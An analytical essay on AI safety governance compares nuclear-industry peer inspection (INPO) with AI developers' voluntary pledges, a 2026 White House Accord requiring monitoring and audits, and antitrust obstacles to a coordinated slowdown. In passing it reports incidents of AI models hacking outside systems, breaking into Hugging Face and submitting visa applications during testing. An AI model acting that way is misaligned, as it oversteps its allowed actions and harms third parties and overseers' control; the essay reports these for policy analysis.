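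Later research complicates this verdict. In two 2013 papers that accounted for companies choosing whether to join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by roughly two-thirds. This is plausibly because an explosion is very expensive for the company that has it, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A pledge without penalties may therefore help members do what is already in their interest but achieve little else.

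After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities responded later that year by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how INPO works. Every year or two, a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant and grades it. The public never sees the grades, but the utilities' chief executives learn them in front of their peers at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer requires membership and takes the grades into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands behind INPO and can close a plant.

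INPO needed that backing at Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania. It had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked only once the regulator had made the consequences of ignoring it obvious.

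Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The effect of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is hard to isolate because every American nuclear utility belonged to it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, damage that both INPO and the commission had missed.

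### Why does it matter that one accident harms everyone?

Rees's title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere could close them all. Suppose ten utilities own one reactor each, and an accident at any of them would cost every owner 1,000. One owner can save 15 a year by skimping on maintenance, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The extra risk gives it an expected loss of 10, so it skimps for a net gain of 5. The other nine also have an expected loss of 10 each, or 90 in all.

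Sharing the loss gives the other nine owners a reason to pay for inspections and to punish the careless one, though it doesn't change that owner's behavior by itself. In this example, a penalty of just over 5 a year is enough to make the owner careful. If an accident harmed only the owner that caused it, the others would have no reason to police that owner. The chemical companies had some of this motive after Bhopal, but they gave their association no way to act on it.

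AI developers share only some of the consequences of one another's safety failures. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the White House called in OpenAI's rivals too, and California's legislators proposed rules for the whole industry. A catastrophe would harm every developer much more. But after a smaller incident, rivals may gain because customers can switch to them.

The nuclear utilities of the 1980s were not tempted to break safety pledges to gain on one another, because most were regional monopolies. An engineer from one utility could teach another how to run its reactor better without either utility losing customers. An AI developer that shows a rival how it trains and tests its models may help that rival catch up. This risk is probably the largest obstacle to copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in AI.

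### What became of the pledges of 2023 and 2024?

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

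*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score 16 companies on how well they kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The study could score only what companies disclosed, so some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't make public. It also had no comparison group, so unlike King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry, it can't show whether signing made any difference.

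The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to define risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The deadline seems to have helped, because several companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, published theirs that month. But METR counted twelve developers with frameworks in March 2025 and the same number in December, so the practice stopped spreading after the summit.

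The promise not to develop a model held up less well than the promise to publish. Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes its strongest safeguards depend on what rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop. Anthropic might reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds. The pledge gave the other signatories no way to dispute that reply or to act if they disagreed.

### What does the White House Accord add?

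President Trump and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) names the six as Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Each company agreed to four layers of control. The Accord gave no dates, but the signatories agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

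| Layer | What each company promises | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
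| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the teams and auditors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

On paper this is stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, because it includes outside audits. However, the December agreement calls only for minimum "internal" standards. If each company writes its own, a developer may pass its audit by meeting a standard that is too low. INPO, by contrast, judges every plant against the same standards. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop shared standards, so this could improve.

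The choice of auditor is another weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would benefit from strict accreditation, but the question is fair, given what happened when garages competed to test cars.

The internal teams will also need the power to stop a project, since they add little if executives can ignore their warnings. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

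The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, can sue companies that deceive customers with promises they don't keep, so it could sue a developer that advertised audits it never had. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

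The government has at least followed up: in early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chair (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force's first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October it had told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

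This gives the Accord someone to ask questions, which the 2023 and Seoul pledges lacked. The arrangement is still much weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own inspectors and a clear legal power to shut a plant. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. A developer might hesitate to report an embarrassing incident to an official who has recently tried to exclude it from government work. INPO keeps its grades private partly because its inspectors depend on candour from the plants they visit.

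### Why did developers ask for permission to slow down together?

The Accord does not limit how fast developers may go, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Several chief executives had asked for such a limit earlier in September. Amodei urged developers to "pace the frontier", and wrote that coordinating on a pace would need a waiver from antitrust (competition) law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wouldn't wait for a waiver, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

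The headline gives the administration's answer. In business slang, a moat is a barrier that keeps competitors out. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

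Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders do, the others get a chance to catch up. If everyone does, the leaders keep their positions, keep selling their existing models and save some of the enormous cost of training new ones. The objection that a slowdown protects the leaders is therefore stronger against an industry-wide limit, though that is also the kind most likely to reduce the danger.

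Anthropic decided in November to delay its next model without any exemption, which is some evidence that it means what it says, though the delay was short. A broad exemption carries a risk whatever the companies' motives, because companies that may legally discuss how fast to develop models could easily go on to discuss what to charge for them.

### What does competition law forbid?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American courts judge agreements among competitors in two ways. They normally condemn outright any agreement to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without considering whether it did any good. For most other agreements, they apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

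A joint pause looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead applies competition law to four kinds of pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
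| By contract | Developers agree to stop when anyone's model fails | Considerable, since courts may condemn it outright |
| Through a shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor and stops when told that any model has failed | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| By law | A statute or regulation requires the pause | None |

A good purpose is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. Informal support from officials doesn't help much either. In 1940 oil companies argued that government employees had known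 about their scheme and tacitly approved it, but the court refused to excuse them.

It is harder to tell whether companies are acting alone or together when their executives negotiate in public. On 18 September, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*). They say the companies illegally agreed, in public, to slow down (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They rely on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver.

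Courts have held that competitors don't break Section 1 merely by watching one another and behaving alike, so the users will have to show a real agreement. Even without an agreement, an executive who publicly invites rivals to hold back can attract the FTC's attention. In 2006 the commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after an executive used a call with stock analysts to signal that the company would end a price war if its rival did. Saying "we will pause if everyone else does" has the same form, though courts and regulators may well treat safety differently from pricing.

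### What can rivals still do together?

Competing developers can legally do quite a lot of safety work together, especially if they avoid prices, customers and release dates. Felstead's list includes testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing methods for making models safer, pooling computing power for safety work and writing technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an agreement to share information about risks. Standards bodies have extra protection because a federal law requires courts to judge their work under the rule of reason. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a commentary by the lawyer Miller, also concludes that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests.

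Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from a lack of official advice. In 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts about AI. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in new guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One expert warned of "a long history" of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

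A review letter would be a sensible way to clear something like a shared system for reporting incidents, but it only states what the department intends to do. Customers can still sue, as the four users did, and a customer who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damage. Companies considering a joint pause would still face that risk even if the government approved their plan.

The companies would also have trouble checking on one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing works only if each firm can tell soon enough that the other has sped up. But competition law discourages rivals from exchanging the relevant facts, such as how large a training run is and when it will finish. An outside evaluator could protect commercial secrets by reviewing every company's plans and reporting only whether each had kept to the agreed pace. The agreement itself would still restrict output.

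Developers can avoid most of this by asking the government for a rule, which American law lets competitors do together even when the rule would benefit them. A legally required pause doesn't violate the Sherman Act, and it also binds companies that would never have signed a pledge.
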